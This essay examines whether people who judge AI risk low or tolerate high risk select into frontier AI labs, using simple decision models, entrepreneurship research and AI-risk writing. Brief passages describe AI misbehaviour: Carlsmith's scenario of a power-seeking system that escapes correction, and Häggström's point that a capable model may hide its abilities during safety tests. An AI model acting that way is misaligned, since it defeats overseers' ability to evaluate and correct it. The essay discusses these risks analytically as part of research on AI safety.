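# Self-selection of optimists and risk-takers into frontier AI development

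## What the argument says and whom it concerns

Self-selection occurs when people choose whether to join a group, and those who join differ from those who could have but didn't. The suspicion about advanced AI is that people who expect it to be safe, or who think a large risk is worth taking, are more likely than others to found, fund or join the companies that build it, and to stay there. If so, the people who decide how fast to go do not represent informed opinion as a whole, and their willingness to proceed is weak evidence that proceeding is safe.

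### The labs, their decisions and the danger

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. *Leading AI companies*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, credits the most powerful systems to "a handful of companies and research labs". Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* lists the five with the most resources: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity.

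Founders decide to start a frontier AI company, investors decide to fund it, and researchers and engineers decide to work there. The lab then repeatedly decides whether to train a more capable model, and whether to release it, keep it for internal use or hold it back. Labs make these decisions largely by themselves. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, the company consults outside experts but judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, though an escape clause made the promise conditional. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, recount that Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, on the ground that less responsible developers might take the lead while it waited.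 In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that both companies had slowed some releases and OpenAI had paused some work, but neither had stopped entirely.

In this argument, catastrophe means human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Company documents often use a much lower threshold. OpenAI's framework, for example, covers any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, which humanity would survive. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) describes how an AI could do something worse. Carlsmith worries that a system able to plan and to understand its strategic position would have reason to gain power over people, because power helps with almost any objective. People could lose control for good if the system's objectives were wrong and they failed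 to correct it in time. Carlsmith put the chance of this by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%.

A person's risk estimate is the probability they give to catastrophe from AI, which people in the field call p(doom). Their risk tolerance is the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still choose to build frontier AI.

### Five premises and two conclusions

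With those terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Informed people differ in their risk estimates and in their risk tolerance.
2. Both differences affect who chooses to build. A lower estimate or a higher tolerance makes a person more likely to found, fund, join or stay at a frontier lab.
3. No selection of equal strength runs the other way and brings worried or cautious people into the same positions.
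4. Superior knowledge does not account for the whole of the resulting difference between builders and other informed people.
5. The people whom this process selects make the decisions about what to train and release.

One conclusion of the argument is that the builders' confidence is weak evidence that building is safe. Suppose a hundred well-informed people disagree widely about the danger of AI, and the ten most hopeful start AI companies. An outsider who asks those ten whether the technology is safe will get ten confident answers. If the danger were twice as large, the group would still have its ten most hopeful members, and their answers would be much the same.

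The other conclusion, about outcomes, is that labs are more likely to build and release dangerous systems than they would be if a representative group of equally informed people made the decisions. This conclusion depends on the builders having power, whereas the conclusion about evidence would apply equally to a self-selected group of commentators. Risk tolerance can also affect outcomes without biasing the evidence. A founder who correctly puts the risk at 15% and goes ahead anyway has misled nobody about the probability, but still exposes everyone else to the danger.

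Neither conclusion is a claim that AI is dangerous. People who enter the field because they are optimistic may be right, and an outsider who disregards their confidence still has to judge the risk from other evidence.

Some of the argument's premises are more secure than others, and the premise that informed people disagree is easy to establish. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts and found that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements, and the experts do not divide neatly into two camps. Safety researchers answered differently from academics and engineers, as one would expect whether beliefs steer people into jobs or jobs shape beliefs.

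Belief plausibly affects the choice to build, because few people want to spend years on a project they expect to end in disaster. But some join in the hope of averting it. These safety-motivated entrants, people or companies that join frontier development mainly to make its outcome safer, are the obvious challenge to the third premise. If enough of them joined and reached senior enough positions, they could cancel the tilt toward optimists and risk-takers.

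Builders would probably reply first that they know more than outsiders. The reply has some force, because lab staff see things that outsiders cannot. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. But the sources also said that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released. These anonymous sources are not a representative sample of the staff, so the report cannot establish what most employees think. It still makes it harder to assume that inside knowledge is what keeps builders calm.

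The same reporting complicates the premise about who decides. Several employees told Mills that executives had become out of touch with the severity of the risks, and some insiders want their companies to stop training new models altogether. Working at a lab evidently does not mean having control over its direction. At Anthropic, very few people have that control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that the company's filing to go public created five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale. According to Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, chief executive Dario Amodei and six others hold 50.1% of the voting power through a single share. Shareholder votes do not decide each release, but Williams and Freund describe only one situation in which Anthropic's policy requires the board and a body called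 the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the company's risk report, which is when the case for going ahead rests partly on how little the company's own models add to the total risk. The argument's conclusion about outcomes therefore depends far more on the beliefs of a few founders and executives than on those of the average engineer.

### Published versions

A similar argument concerns when human-level AI will arrive instead of whether it will be safe. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that expert forecasts come out too early because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to specialise in AGI. In the forecasts it examines, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that specialty. It acknowledges that expertise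 or wishful thinking could explain the gap, and treats the size of the gap as a probable upper limit on the bias.

They also point out that sorting people into groups by optimism does not bias a forecast if every group is represented in proportion. The bias arises because AI and AGI researchers made most of the predictions (29 of the 41 statements since 2000 in the main dataset). The same problem applies to building frontier AI, where the imbalance is greater because people who stay out of the labs have almost no say in what the labs release. However, a bias towards early dates does not prove a bias towards low risk estimates, since someone can expect AGI very soon and be frightened for that reason.

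Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the point about safety most bluntly in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would kill everyone. Under the heading "What Kind of Person Does It Take?" they suggest that the leading labs are run by the kind of people who could convince themselves that building it would be all right, even though nearly all of them had seen the arguments to the contrary. They recall that in 2015, anyone who said publicly that superintelligence would destroy the world, and that this was unacceptable, met with puzzled looks and little sympathy. Yudkowsky and Soares write that some people already worried that the technical problem might be as hard as launching rockets, but "None of them founded OpenAI", and that those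 who understood the threat "simply didn't start AI companies".

Yudkowsky and Soares hedge this more than the quotations suggest. The passage begins with "perhaps", and "(Or so we guess.)" comes just before its conclusion. Elsewhere on the page they give a more everyday example: the chief executive of a bold new startup tends to overestimate its chances because that sort of person is more likely to try. They add that the people in charge of AI are not especially reckless, which suggests that founders are selected for what they believe rather than for how much they would gamble. They also offer several explanations that don't involve selection: money and status, a culture that has got used to risks no bridge engineer would tolerate, and the possibility that people who talk about extinction do not quite believe their own words. They think it hardly matters which explanation is correct.

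The passage is weak evidence. It is the recollection of two people who had already concluded that superintelligence is lethal, and readers who have not reached that conclusion cannot accept "understood the threat" as a neutral description. The argument also risks circularity. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. If founding a lab shows that such a person never really believed this, no founder could count as evidence against the theory. These objections do not affect the modest claim about startups, which does not require the pessimists to be right.

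*AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay about how to expand the field of safety research, attributes the selection to temperament. It argues that the sceptical, risk-averse thinking that makes people alert to catastrophe is poorly suited to persuading investors and starting companies. This selection by risk tolerance would occur even if founders and non-founders agreed on every probability.

Carlsmith reaches the conclusion about outcomes without making any claim about who enters the field. Once some actors can build dangerously capable systems, more will be able to over time, and unless they coordinate, they will differ in beliefs, values and incentives. Even if most are careful, some probably will not be. Some may be overconfident that their systems are under control or dismissive of the harm a failure would do, while others may tolerate more risk or care more about profit and power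 than about harm to society. In a footnote, Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win the auction. The unilateralist's curse is the corresponding idea for cases where any one party can act alone, so that the most optimistic party decides for all. Carlsmith adds that, after entry, developers who spend less on safety may scale up faster, which would put the most powerful systems in the hands of the least cautious, although responsible actors may also attract more talent and resources.

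This reasoning would hold even if the builders had been chosen at random, because it needs only variation among a large enough number of actors. Self-selection means that the pool also leans towards confidence from the start. Because only a handful of labs are at the frontier, the number of actors matters less than in Carlsmith's picture, and the lean towards confidence matters more. Carlsmith treats what actually happens with AI as an empirical question. Similar dynamics plausibly exist in many industries, but drug companies, for instance, compete hard without an evident race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation and legal liability hold them back.

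### Beliefs before joining and beliefs after

Suppose two engineers at the same lab both put the risk of catastrophe at 2%. One already thought so at university and took the job partly for that reason, which is self-selection. The other began at 20%, joined for the salary, and came down to 2% over three years among colleagues who thought the worry was overdone. This is influence after entry, because working in the field changed the engineer's estimate.

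People's views may change after they enter the field because they learn more about AI, in which case the change reflects superior knowledge and outsiders should take it seriously. The change may also come from bias. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) suggests that confirmation bias can blind people to the risks, and so can the desire to see their own decisions as right, which may be driven by money, a flattering self-image or an appetite for power. Working in the field can also make people more worried, since the worried employees in Mills's reporting presumably thought the work acceptable when they joined.

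Neither history fits some builders, who think the danger is large and go ahead anyway. Elon Musk said in 2025 that fear of making *Terminator* real had slowed him down for years, until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and chose to take part. Goedecke argues in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that many AI researchers sincerely fear extinction but keep working because they expect someone to build superintelligence anyway. (Goedecke uses "AI researcher" to mean someone who thinks there is a chance that AI kills everyone, so the essay is not evidence of how common the fear is among lab staff generally.) What sets such people apart may be their belief that others will build the technology anyway, so that abstaining would change only who does the building. They need not have a low estimate of the risk or an unusual appetite for it.

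All this limits what any one kind of evidence can establish. Surveys can show that informed people disagree, and perhaps that builders are more hopeful, but a survey taken at a single moment cannot distinguish an engineer who joined a lab believing the risk was 2% from one who came to believe it after joining. Testing whether beliefs affect the choice to build requires evidence about who founded a lab, whom investors backed, and who took or turned down a job. What lab leaders and staff say about the danger helps to show whether builders hold low estimates of it or hold high ones and proceed anyway. The careers of safety-motivated entrants help to show whether an opposite selection is strong enough to cancel the effect. Researchers can check the premise about superior knowledge in other hazardous occupations by comparing practitioners' confidence with the accidents that followed. Evidence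 for the premise about who decides comes from share structures, company policies and accounts of what happens when staff object.

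## Low risk estimates and high risk tolerance as separate routes

A short calculation separates a low risk estimate from a high risk tolerance as reasons for building frontier AI. Say that a person gains G if AI goes well, loses L if it ends in catastrophe, and gets zero by not building. G and L measure how much the person cares about each outcome, so they can include strangers' lives as well as money or fame. If the person's risk estimate is p, building is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, which is above zero when

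p < G/(G + L).

The right-hand side is the person's risk tolerance, which depends only on the size of the loss relative to the gain. If L equals G, the limit is 50%, and if L is nine times G, it is 10%. According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Someone who applied that limit to AI would have to consider catastrophe about 100,000 times as bad as success is good.

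### The same choice for opposite reasons

Three imaginary engineers have each received an offer from a frontier lab.

| Engineer | Risk estimate | Loss compared with gain | Risk tolerance | Builds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2% | 20 times | 4.8% | Yes |
| Ben | 20% | 3 times | 25% | Yes |
| Cora | 20% | 20 times | 4.8% | No |

Ada and Ben both take the job, but they agree on very little. Ben shares Cora's view of how likely catastrophe is, and Ada shares Cora's view of how bad it would be. An outsider who knows only that Ben works at a lab can infer that his estimate is below his tolerance, but not what either number is. Ben puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five, so his decision doesn't mean he thinks AI is safe. Researchers can tell Ada from Ben only by asking about the estimate and the tolerance separately, as in a few surveys.

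The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published both his risk tolerance and his risk estimate while working on AI safety at OpenAI. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%, a limit that implies he considers the loss 49 times as large as the gain. In *On being wrong about AI*, he also gave about 2% as his estimate for the classic scenario in which an AI with a badly chosen goal, such as making paperclips, destroys humanity. He joked that he had taken the geometric mean of his rationalist friends' 50% and his other friends' 0.1%. The match between his tolerance and his estimate is a coincidence, because they measure different things. He gave a much higher probability to an existential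 catastrophe in which AI plays some causal part, so whether his estimate is within his tolerance depends on which catastrophes he counts.

The risk a builder will tolerate also depends on what he thinks would happen without AI. Setting the value of not building at zero hides that opinion. On a scale where catastrophe scores 0 and a good future with AI scores 100, someone who gives the world without AI a 95 has 5 points to gain and 95 to lose, so he tolerates up to a 5% risk of catastrophe. Someone who gives it a 70 has 30 to gain and 70 to lose, and tolerates up to 30%. Pessimism about the world without AI therefore makes a person more tolerant of AI risk, even if he has no taste for gambling. Aaronson seems to reason partly this way. He describes himself as a long-standing pessimist about climate change, war and the survival of liberal democracy, and wants to see whether AI can help.

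Risk tolerance may fall as people get richer. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a student thesis, describes a model by the economist Charles Jones for finding the level of wealth at which people would stop using a risky AI that was making them richer. By that reasoning, an extra billion dollars should do little to tempt a founder who already has several billion, unless the founder wants something other than consumption.

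The rule also has to apply to the whole programme rather than to each model. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that a company which accepts a 2% risk for one model would presumably accept it again for the next, and its competitors would do the same. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving would drop below half after 35 releases. Keeping the total risk to 2% leaves very little for any single model, so a builder who checks each release against the full limit will end up taking far more risk than they meant to accept.

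### When someone else would build anyway

Cora turned the job down because she compared building with a world in which nobody builds. Now she comes to believe that if she refuses, a rival will build instead, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, and that if she builds, the rival won't. Her choice is between her own 20% and the rival's 30%. Write q for the rival's risk. Abstaining is now worth (1 − q)G − qL, and building is better by

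(q − p)(G + L).

This is positive whenever p is below q, whatever the sizes of G and L, so Cora's risk tolerance no longer affects her decision. This is a third route into building. She takes the job even though she still thinks catastrophe would be twenty times as bad as success would be good, and still puts its probability at 20%. A person who counted the loss as a thousand times the gain would take it too.

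Few people are certain that a rival will build, and the rule extends easily to those who are unsure. If Cora thinks the rival will build with probability r, her limit becomes a weighted average of her own tolerance and the rival's risk:

p < (1 − r) × tolerance + r × q.

With her numbers, she builds if she thinks the rival is more than about 60% likely to go ahead. A modest change in how inevitable AI seems can therefore turn a cautious person into a builder without changing her view of the danger. The calculation favors building because it assumes that her project completely replaces the rival's and doesn't speed up anyone else.

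It also relies on her judgment that she is safer than the rival, and the rival may think the reverse. Häggström, drawing on an earlier history of the companies, recounts that DeepMind set out to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and that Anthropic and then xAI grew out of distrust of OpenAI. If each founder put their own risk at 20% and everybody else's at 30%, all of them would enter, and at least some would be wrong to think they were safer. Self-selection through the third route therefore favours people who think they are more careful than others, even if they are pessimistic about AI.

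If Cora considered herself as safe as the rival, her estimate would equal q and the formula would give zero. Any private benefit, however small, would then decide her choice. *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes an OpenAI researcher who thinks that OpenAI would probably destroy the world without their help, and that Google would do so if OpenAI closed, so they might as well take a six- or seven-figure salary. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there may be a grain of truth in this but think it explains less than cynics suppose.

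Such a situation is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that description. It doesn't fit Cora, for example, because if she knows the rival has stopped, building alone is worth −3.2G to her and stopping is worth zero, so she stops too. Two people like Cora would both be content not to build, provided each could trust the other. Ben would build even if he knew the rival had stopped.

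Real people seldom follow only one route. Elon Musk said that AI was coming whether he took part or not, which is Cora's reason. He also said, in remarks quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, that AI would most likely be good for humanity, which is closer to Ada's reason, and added that even if it were not, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Häggström's explanations for why labs proceed are similarly mixed. Some concern rivals, such as the belief that someone else would build AI anyway or that humanity needs one's own company to get there first. A company culture of "we can handle it" lowers the risk estimate, while short-term commercial incentives increase the gain from proceeding. Häggström thinks all of these contribute to the race, but stresses that explaining the labs' behavior does not excuse it.

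### People who do not count replacement as a loss

The calculation assumes that losing control to machines would be bad, which some prominent people in AI appear to doubt. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards, asked in a 2015 talk whether it would be so bad if AI killed everyone and humans were not the last form of intelligent life. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, which quotes the talk, also quotes him as saying that "we should not resist succession". The abstract of his more recent talk, *The future of AI*, calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, if one chooses to see it that way, and something to meet with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

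Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a similar view, although it comes to the public through other people. In the account that *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes, Page told Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win, and called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* relays a passage from the book *Life 3.0* in which Page argues that digital life is a natural and desirable stage of cosmic evolution. Page has neither confirmed nor denied another of Musk's recollections, that he talked of building a "digital god", according to International Business Times UK's *Who Is Larry Page?*

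If a person considers replacement no loss, L is zero and the limit rises to 100%. If they consider it a gain, no risk estimate is high enough to stop them. On paper this is the most extreme risk tolerance possible, but the label is misleading. Unlike Ben, who knows he is gambling with something precious, a person who would welcome replacement isn't gambling, and might be timid about everything they do regard as a danger. They disagree with Cora about values, so better information about the odds would not settle the disagreement.

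Sutton's fuller statement of his position fits this description less well than the quotations do. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for expecting succession either to digital intelligence or to humans augmented by AI: no authority speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He also said that some outcomes within that future would be bad, and that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. If he means this, he counts violent replacement as a real loss, and the relevant p is the probability of violent replacement alone. Someone who gave succession a 60% chance and thought a tenth of those futures would be violent would put the risk at 6%. On the same estimates, the risk is 60% for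 anyone who counts every permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe.

He also told Patel that he is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which is how a low score for the world without AI would affect someone. His premise that nobody can coordinate humanity leads towards Cora's reasoning, though he does not seem to regret it.

It is hard to say how common such views are. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that David A. Price, writing in the *Wall Street Journal*, called the people who hold them "cheerful apocalyptics" and treated them as a third type beside optimists and doomers. In the essay, as quoted by Slashdot, Price says the position is niche but has influential believers. Sutton does build AI, but not at a frontier lab. In 2026 he left one research firm to found another, Oak Lab, which BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton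 founds new research lab* describes as a boutique company that wants to reduce the computing power AI needs. A few people with these views could matter a good deal in the right roles, but the views do not explain why thousands of engineers take jobs at OpenAI or Google.

### People who think AGI is far off

Someone who considers AGI very dangerous but doesn't expect it soon presents a different complication. Suppose an engineer thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving during the project, and a 40% chance of leading to catastrophe if it does. The engineer's overall risk estimate is 2%, the same as Ada's, and the engineer joins because the lab will produce useful software in the meantime.

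The engineer's risk estimate is low because they doubt AGI will arrive soon, so only evidence about timing will shift it. A paper on how hard it is to control AGI would barely affect the estimate, because the engineer already believes control is hard. If surprising advances raised the chance of AGI to 90%, the estimate would rise to 36%, well above both Ben's and Ada's limits. The engineer ought then to resign, but by that point they may have a senior post, shares in the company and a new belief that somebody else would do the work anyway.

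### What economists found about risk and optimism

Economists' main theories of who starts companies differ in the same way as Ada and Ben. Kihlstrom and Laffont (1979), in *A General Equilibrium Entrepreneurial Theory of Firm Formation Based on Risk Aversion*, built a model on attitudes to risk. *The Impact of Entrepreneurial Risk Aversion on Wages in General Equilibrium* summarizes it as saying that less risk-averse people become entrepreneurs and more risk-averse people become their employees. The model doesn't require anyone to hold mistaken beliefs, because founders accept uncertain profits simply by being less bothered by uncertainty.

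*A General Equilibrium Theory of Occupational Choice under Optimistic Beliefs* (Dell'Era, Opromolla and Santos-Pinto, 2018) presents a model in which everyone is indifferent to risk, but some people overestimate their ability as entrepreneurs by a fixed factor. If realists find it worth starting a firm once their ability reaches 60 on some scale, people who overrate themselves by a fifth will start one at 50. All founders between 50 and 60 are therefore optimists, while realists in that range stay in paid jobs, even those who are more capable than some of the founders. The model accounts for the finding, which had puzzled economists, that entrepreneurs on average earn no more than employees. One study the paper cites found that after ten years in business, the median entrepreneur earned 35% less than someone who had spent the same ten years in a paid job.

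Low earnings alone don't show which theory is right, because people who don't mind risk might accept them knowingly. Forecasts that turned out too hopeful are better evidence, and Dell'Era and colleagues review several. In British household data from the 1990s, both entrepreneurs and employees were too optimistic about their finances, but entrepreneurs were more so. Entrepreneurs were 4.6 times as likely to predict an improvement and then see a decline as to make the opposite mistake, compared with 2.9 times for employees.

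Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag (2016), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship*, measured the risk attitudes of 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 employees in the Netherlands. They asked people how willing they were to take risks, and had them choose between safe and uncertain options for real money. These choices let the researchers separate risk aversion, the willingness to give up some expected money for certainty, from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

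Entrepreneurs described themselves as less risk-averse than managers did, and managers as less risk-averse than employees did. When money was at stake, entrepreneurs and managers were about equally risk-averse, and both were less so than employees. (Dell'Era and colleagues cite this study as evidence that entrepreneurs' risk attitudes match those of wage earners, which is true of managers but not of other employees.) Entrepreneurs were, however, less loss-averse than both groups. A further experiment with 1,931 people replicated this result, in part by comparing what participants would pay for a bread tray with what they would accept to part with one.

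Under the rule, a less loss-averse person has a smaller L for the same G, and so a higher limit. This is some evidence that founders differ in tolerance and not only in belief. But Koudstaal and colleagues could not tell whether less loss-averse people become entrepreneurs or whether running a business makes losses easier to bear. They also found that how people described their own attitude to risk reflected a mixture of risk aversion, loss aversion and dislike of unknown odds, so a founder who claims to be comfortable with risk may be describing any of these.

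It has become less clear whether entrepreneurs are more optimistic than managers. *Are Entrepreneurs more Optimistic and Overconfident than Managers and Employees?* (2015) reported that entrepreneurs had the most optimistic general outlook of the three groups. But in *Optimism and Overconfidence of Strategic Decision Makers*, Chochoiek, Rosendahl Huber and Sloof (2025) surveyed 2,404 people and found that entrepreneurs and managers were equally optimistic and equally prone to overestimate their own abilities, and that both groups were more so than employees. They tentatively suggest that these traits belong to strategic decision makers in general, whether or not they bear the full risk of their decisions. If the same is true in AI, replacing a lab's founder with a professional manager would not put a less optimistic person in charge.

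Both routes have some support among ordinary entrepreneurs, and optimism also appears among non-founders. It is unclear how much of this applies to frontier AI, because the people who took the risks in these studies bore the losses themselves.

### Risk to oneself and risk to strangers

An astronaut who would accept a 25% chance of dying on a great mission counts her own death as a loss three times the size of the gain from success. If a failed launch would also destroy a town, and she counts those deaths as a further seventeen times the gain, the highest chance of failure she would accept drops to 4.8%, even though she is as willing as before to risk her own life. Someone who knew only her record of dangerous flights would badly misjudge how much risk she would accept for the town.

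The Dutch experiments cannot show how founders would decide in the astronaut's second case. They measured how people handle modest amounts of their own money, and participants who lost could carry on with life as before. People with low loss aversion may or may not be indifferent to other people's losses. Aaronson's Faust parameter is more relevant because it measures how much risk to everyone a person would accept.

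The fact that builders would die along with everybody else protects strangers less than it seems to, because builders also stand to gain more if AI goes well. In a simple example, two people care only about themselves, and death is a loss of 99 units for each. If AI goes well, an ordinary citizen gains 1 unit and a founder, who also gets wealth and fame, gains 11. The citizen would accept at most a 1% risk of death, and the founder at most 10%. They value their lives equally and are equally averse to risk, yet the founder would accept risks between 1% and 10% that the citizen would refuse.

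Häggström illustrates the moral problem with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver would die too, but still asks the passengers. AI companies, Häggström observes, have asked almost none of the eight billion people affected. He admits that the medical concept of informed consent does not fit projects on this scale well. Giving every person a veto would block all large projects, but without one, some people will be exposed to risks they never accepted. He proposes democratic consent instead, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

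Aaronson objects by asking who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power or the car, all of which upended society without a vote. The comparison works for upheaval in general but less well for extinction, because people who disliked the results of the printing press could still respond to them.

### What would change each builder's decision

If convincing new evidence put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, Ada would stop, since that is more than double her limit. Ben would continue with more enthusiasm, because he had estimated the risk at 20%. They would agree about the danger but act differently, which suggests that they had different reasons from the start. Evidence would stop Ben only if it raised his estimate above 25%.

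For people like Ada, then, the remedy is good evidence that arrives early enough. Häggström doubts that the labs' own safety tests can provide it. A finite set of tests cannot cover every situation a model will encounter, a capable model may hide its abilities during tests, and testers have to run the model before they know whether running it is safe. He would require developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model. That would matter most for Ada, because she could no longer treat a failure to find danger as confirmation that the risk is low.

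Ben needs an outside limit because he is willing to take more risk than others would accept. The threat of lawsuits restrains many industries, but it would do little here because nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, so the limit has to apply before the system is built or released. Häggström favours strict regulation, first in the United States and soon afterwards through binding international agreements. Aaronson is warier of restrictions. He argues that the campaigners who made nuclear power slow and expensive felt certain they were saving the world, but drove it towards fossil fuels. His example is a reason to examine the harm any limit could do, but it does not show that builders should set the limit.

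Evidence that AI in general is more dangerous than Cora thought would not necessarily stop her from building it. It might raise her estimate of the risk posed by her own lab from 20% to 40% and by her rival's from 30% to 50%. She would be more frightened, but she would keep building because the gap between the two risks would be the same. She would stop if she learned that her lab was no safer than the rival's, or that the rival would hold back if she did.

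The AI researcher David Krueger thinks that many lab leaders are in roughly this position. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026, published by openparliament.ca, he described the chief executives as desperate for something to defuse the race but generally convinced that nothing could. He thinks they are wrong, because the race depends on huge numbers of computer chips and on energy for data centres, and governments could restrict access to both. He also listed other motives, including money and, for some people, the wish to see AI replace humanity. An agreement among rivals would not remove either of these.

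If everyone in the race were like Cora, an agreement to stop would need only reliable proof that the others had stopped, since none of them would want to build if the others didn't. Even with that proof, Ada would see no need to stop, and Ben would think the gamble worthwhile. Either could break the agreement or decline to join it, which would give Cora a reason to build again. An agreement meant to hold Cora back would therefore need both inspections to reassure her and penalties strong enough to bind Ada and Ben.

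## Why selection favours mistaken optimism even among unbiased people

Ada, Ben and Cora differed in their beliefs, risk tolerance and expectations of rivals. But even if everyone had the same risk tolerance, cared equally about strangers and read the evidence without bias, the people who build AI would still tend to underestimate the danger. Unbiased people make mistakes in both directions, and those whose mistakes make AI look safer are more likely to build it.

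### Sorting an even scatter of estimates

Suppose the evidence best supports a 10% risk of catastrophe, and informed people's estimates scatter around that figure. The scatter can't be symmetric in percentage points, because an estimate can be thirty points too high but no more than ten too low. It can be symmetric in log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. A 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9, and the log-odds is the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(1/9), or about −2.2. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and subtracting 1 divides them by the same amount.

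If the estimates follow a bell curve in log-odds, centred on −2.2 with a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of people put the risk between 4% and 23%. That is modest disagreement for this subject, given that estimates among Aaronson's friends ranged from 0.1% to 50%.

If the more optimistic half builds, the builders' average log-odds is −2.2 − 0.8 = −3.0, because the average member of the lower half of a bell curve lies 0.8 standard deviations below the centre. That is odds of about 1 to 20, or a risk of 4.8%. The people who stay out typically estimate 20%. An outsider who saw the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of about four might suspect that one group is biased, though neither is. If only the most optimistic tenth builds, the average builder lies 1.75 standard deviations below the centre, at odds of about 1 to 52, or a risk of 1.9%.

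The gap grows with the amount of disagreement, as the same calculation shows for other spreads.

| Standard deviation in log-odds | Typical estimate if the most optimistic half builds | If the most optimistic tenth builds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.3% |

Real sorting is much looser than this, because people also choose jobs for the salary, the city and the colleagues. If overall inclination to build correlates at only 0.3 with optimism about risk, the tenth of people most inclined to build will typically estimate the risk at 6.2% instead of 1.9%. So the argument depends both on people disagreeing about risk and on their beliefs about it having a fair amount of influence on who builds.

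Whether selection favours mistaken optimism also depends on what "unbiased" means. In the example, it means that errors cancel out across people. But a person can also be unbiased in the sense that 5% of the things she gives a 5% chance actually happen. To be unbiased in this way, she must already have allowed for the possibility that her reading of the evidence is a fluke, so her low estimate isn't a mistake given what she knows. But she may not know how everyone else read the evidence. If she learns that nine out of ten equally informed people thought the risk was higher, she has a new reason to raise her estimate. A low estimate from such a person is therefore suspect if it is the lowest in a large group, but not simply because it is low.

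### Choosing among one's own options

The same effect occurs when one person compares several options. *Optimizer's curse* quotes an illustration by the decision theorists James Smith and Robert Winkler, in which someone evaluates three options that are all worth zero. Each evaluation has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the three evaluations will be 0.85 too high.

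A lab that chooses whichever safety plan looks least risky will tend to underestimate that plan's risk, even if it favours none of the plans beforehand. For example, if three plans each carry a 10% risk, and the lab's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the plan it picks will typically appear to carry a risk of about 4.5%.

Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, built a theory of overconfidence on this mechanism. His agents are rational but have different prior beliefs, the beliefs they hold before seeing any evidence. An agent who picks the action that seems most likely to succeed is more likely to overrate its chances than to underrate them. An AI researcher who compares a university post, a government job and a frontier lab, and joins the lab because it seems the best way to make AI go well, is probably overrating the lab.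 A researcher who chose the government job for the same reason is probably overrating that job, so the mechanism isn't specific to builders, but builders' errors could do more damage.

In Van den Steen's model, the same mechanism also leads agents to credit success to their own choices and blame failure on outside events, and too many of them expect to outperform the others. This bears on the third route into building, in which founders enter because each believes a rival would be more dangerous. Four founders with different ideas about how to make AI safe will each choose the approach they rate highest, so each will see the other three as using inferior methods. All four can sincerely believe they run the safest lab without being vain.

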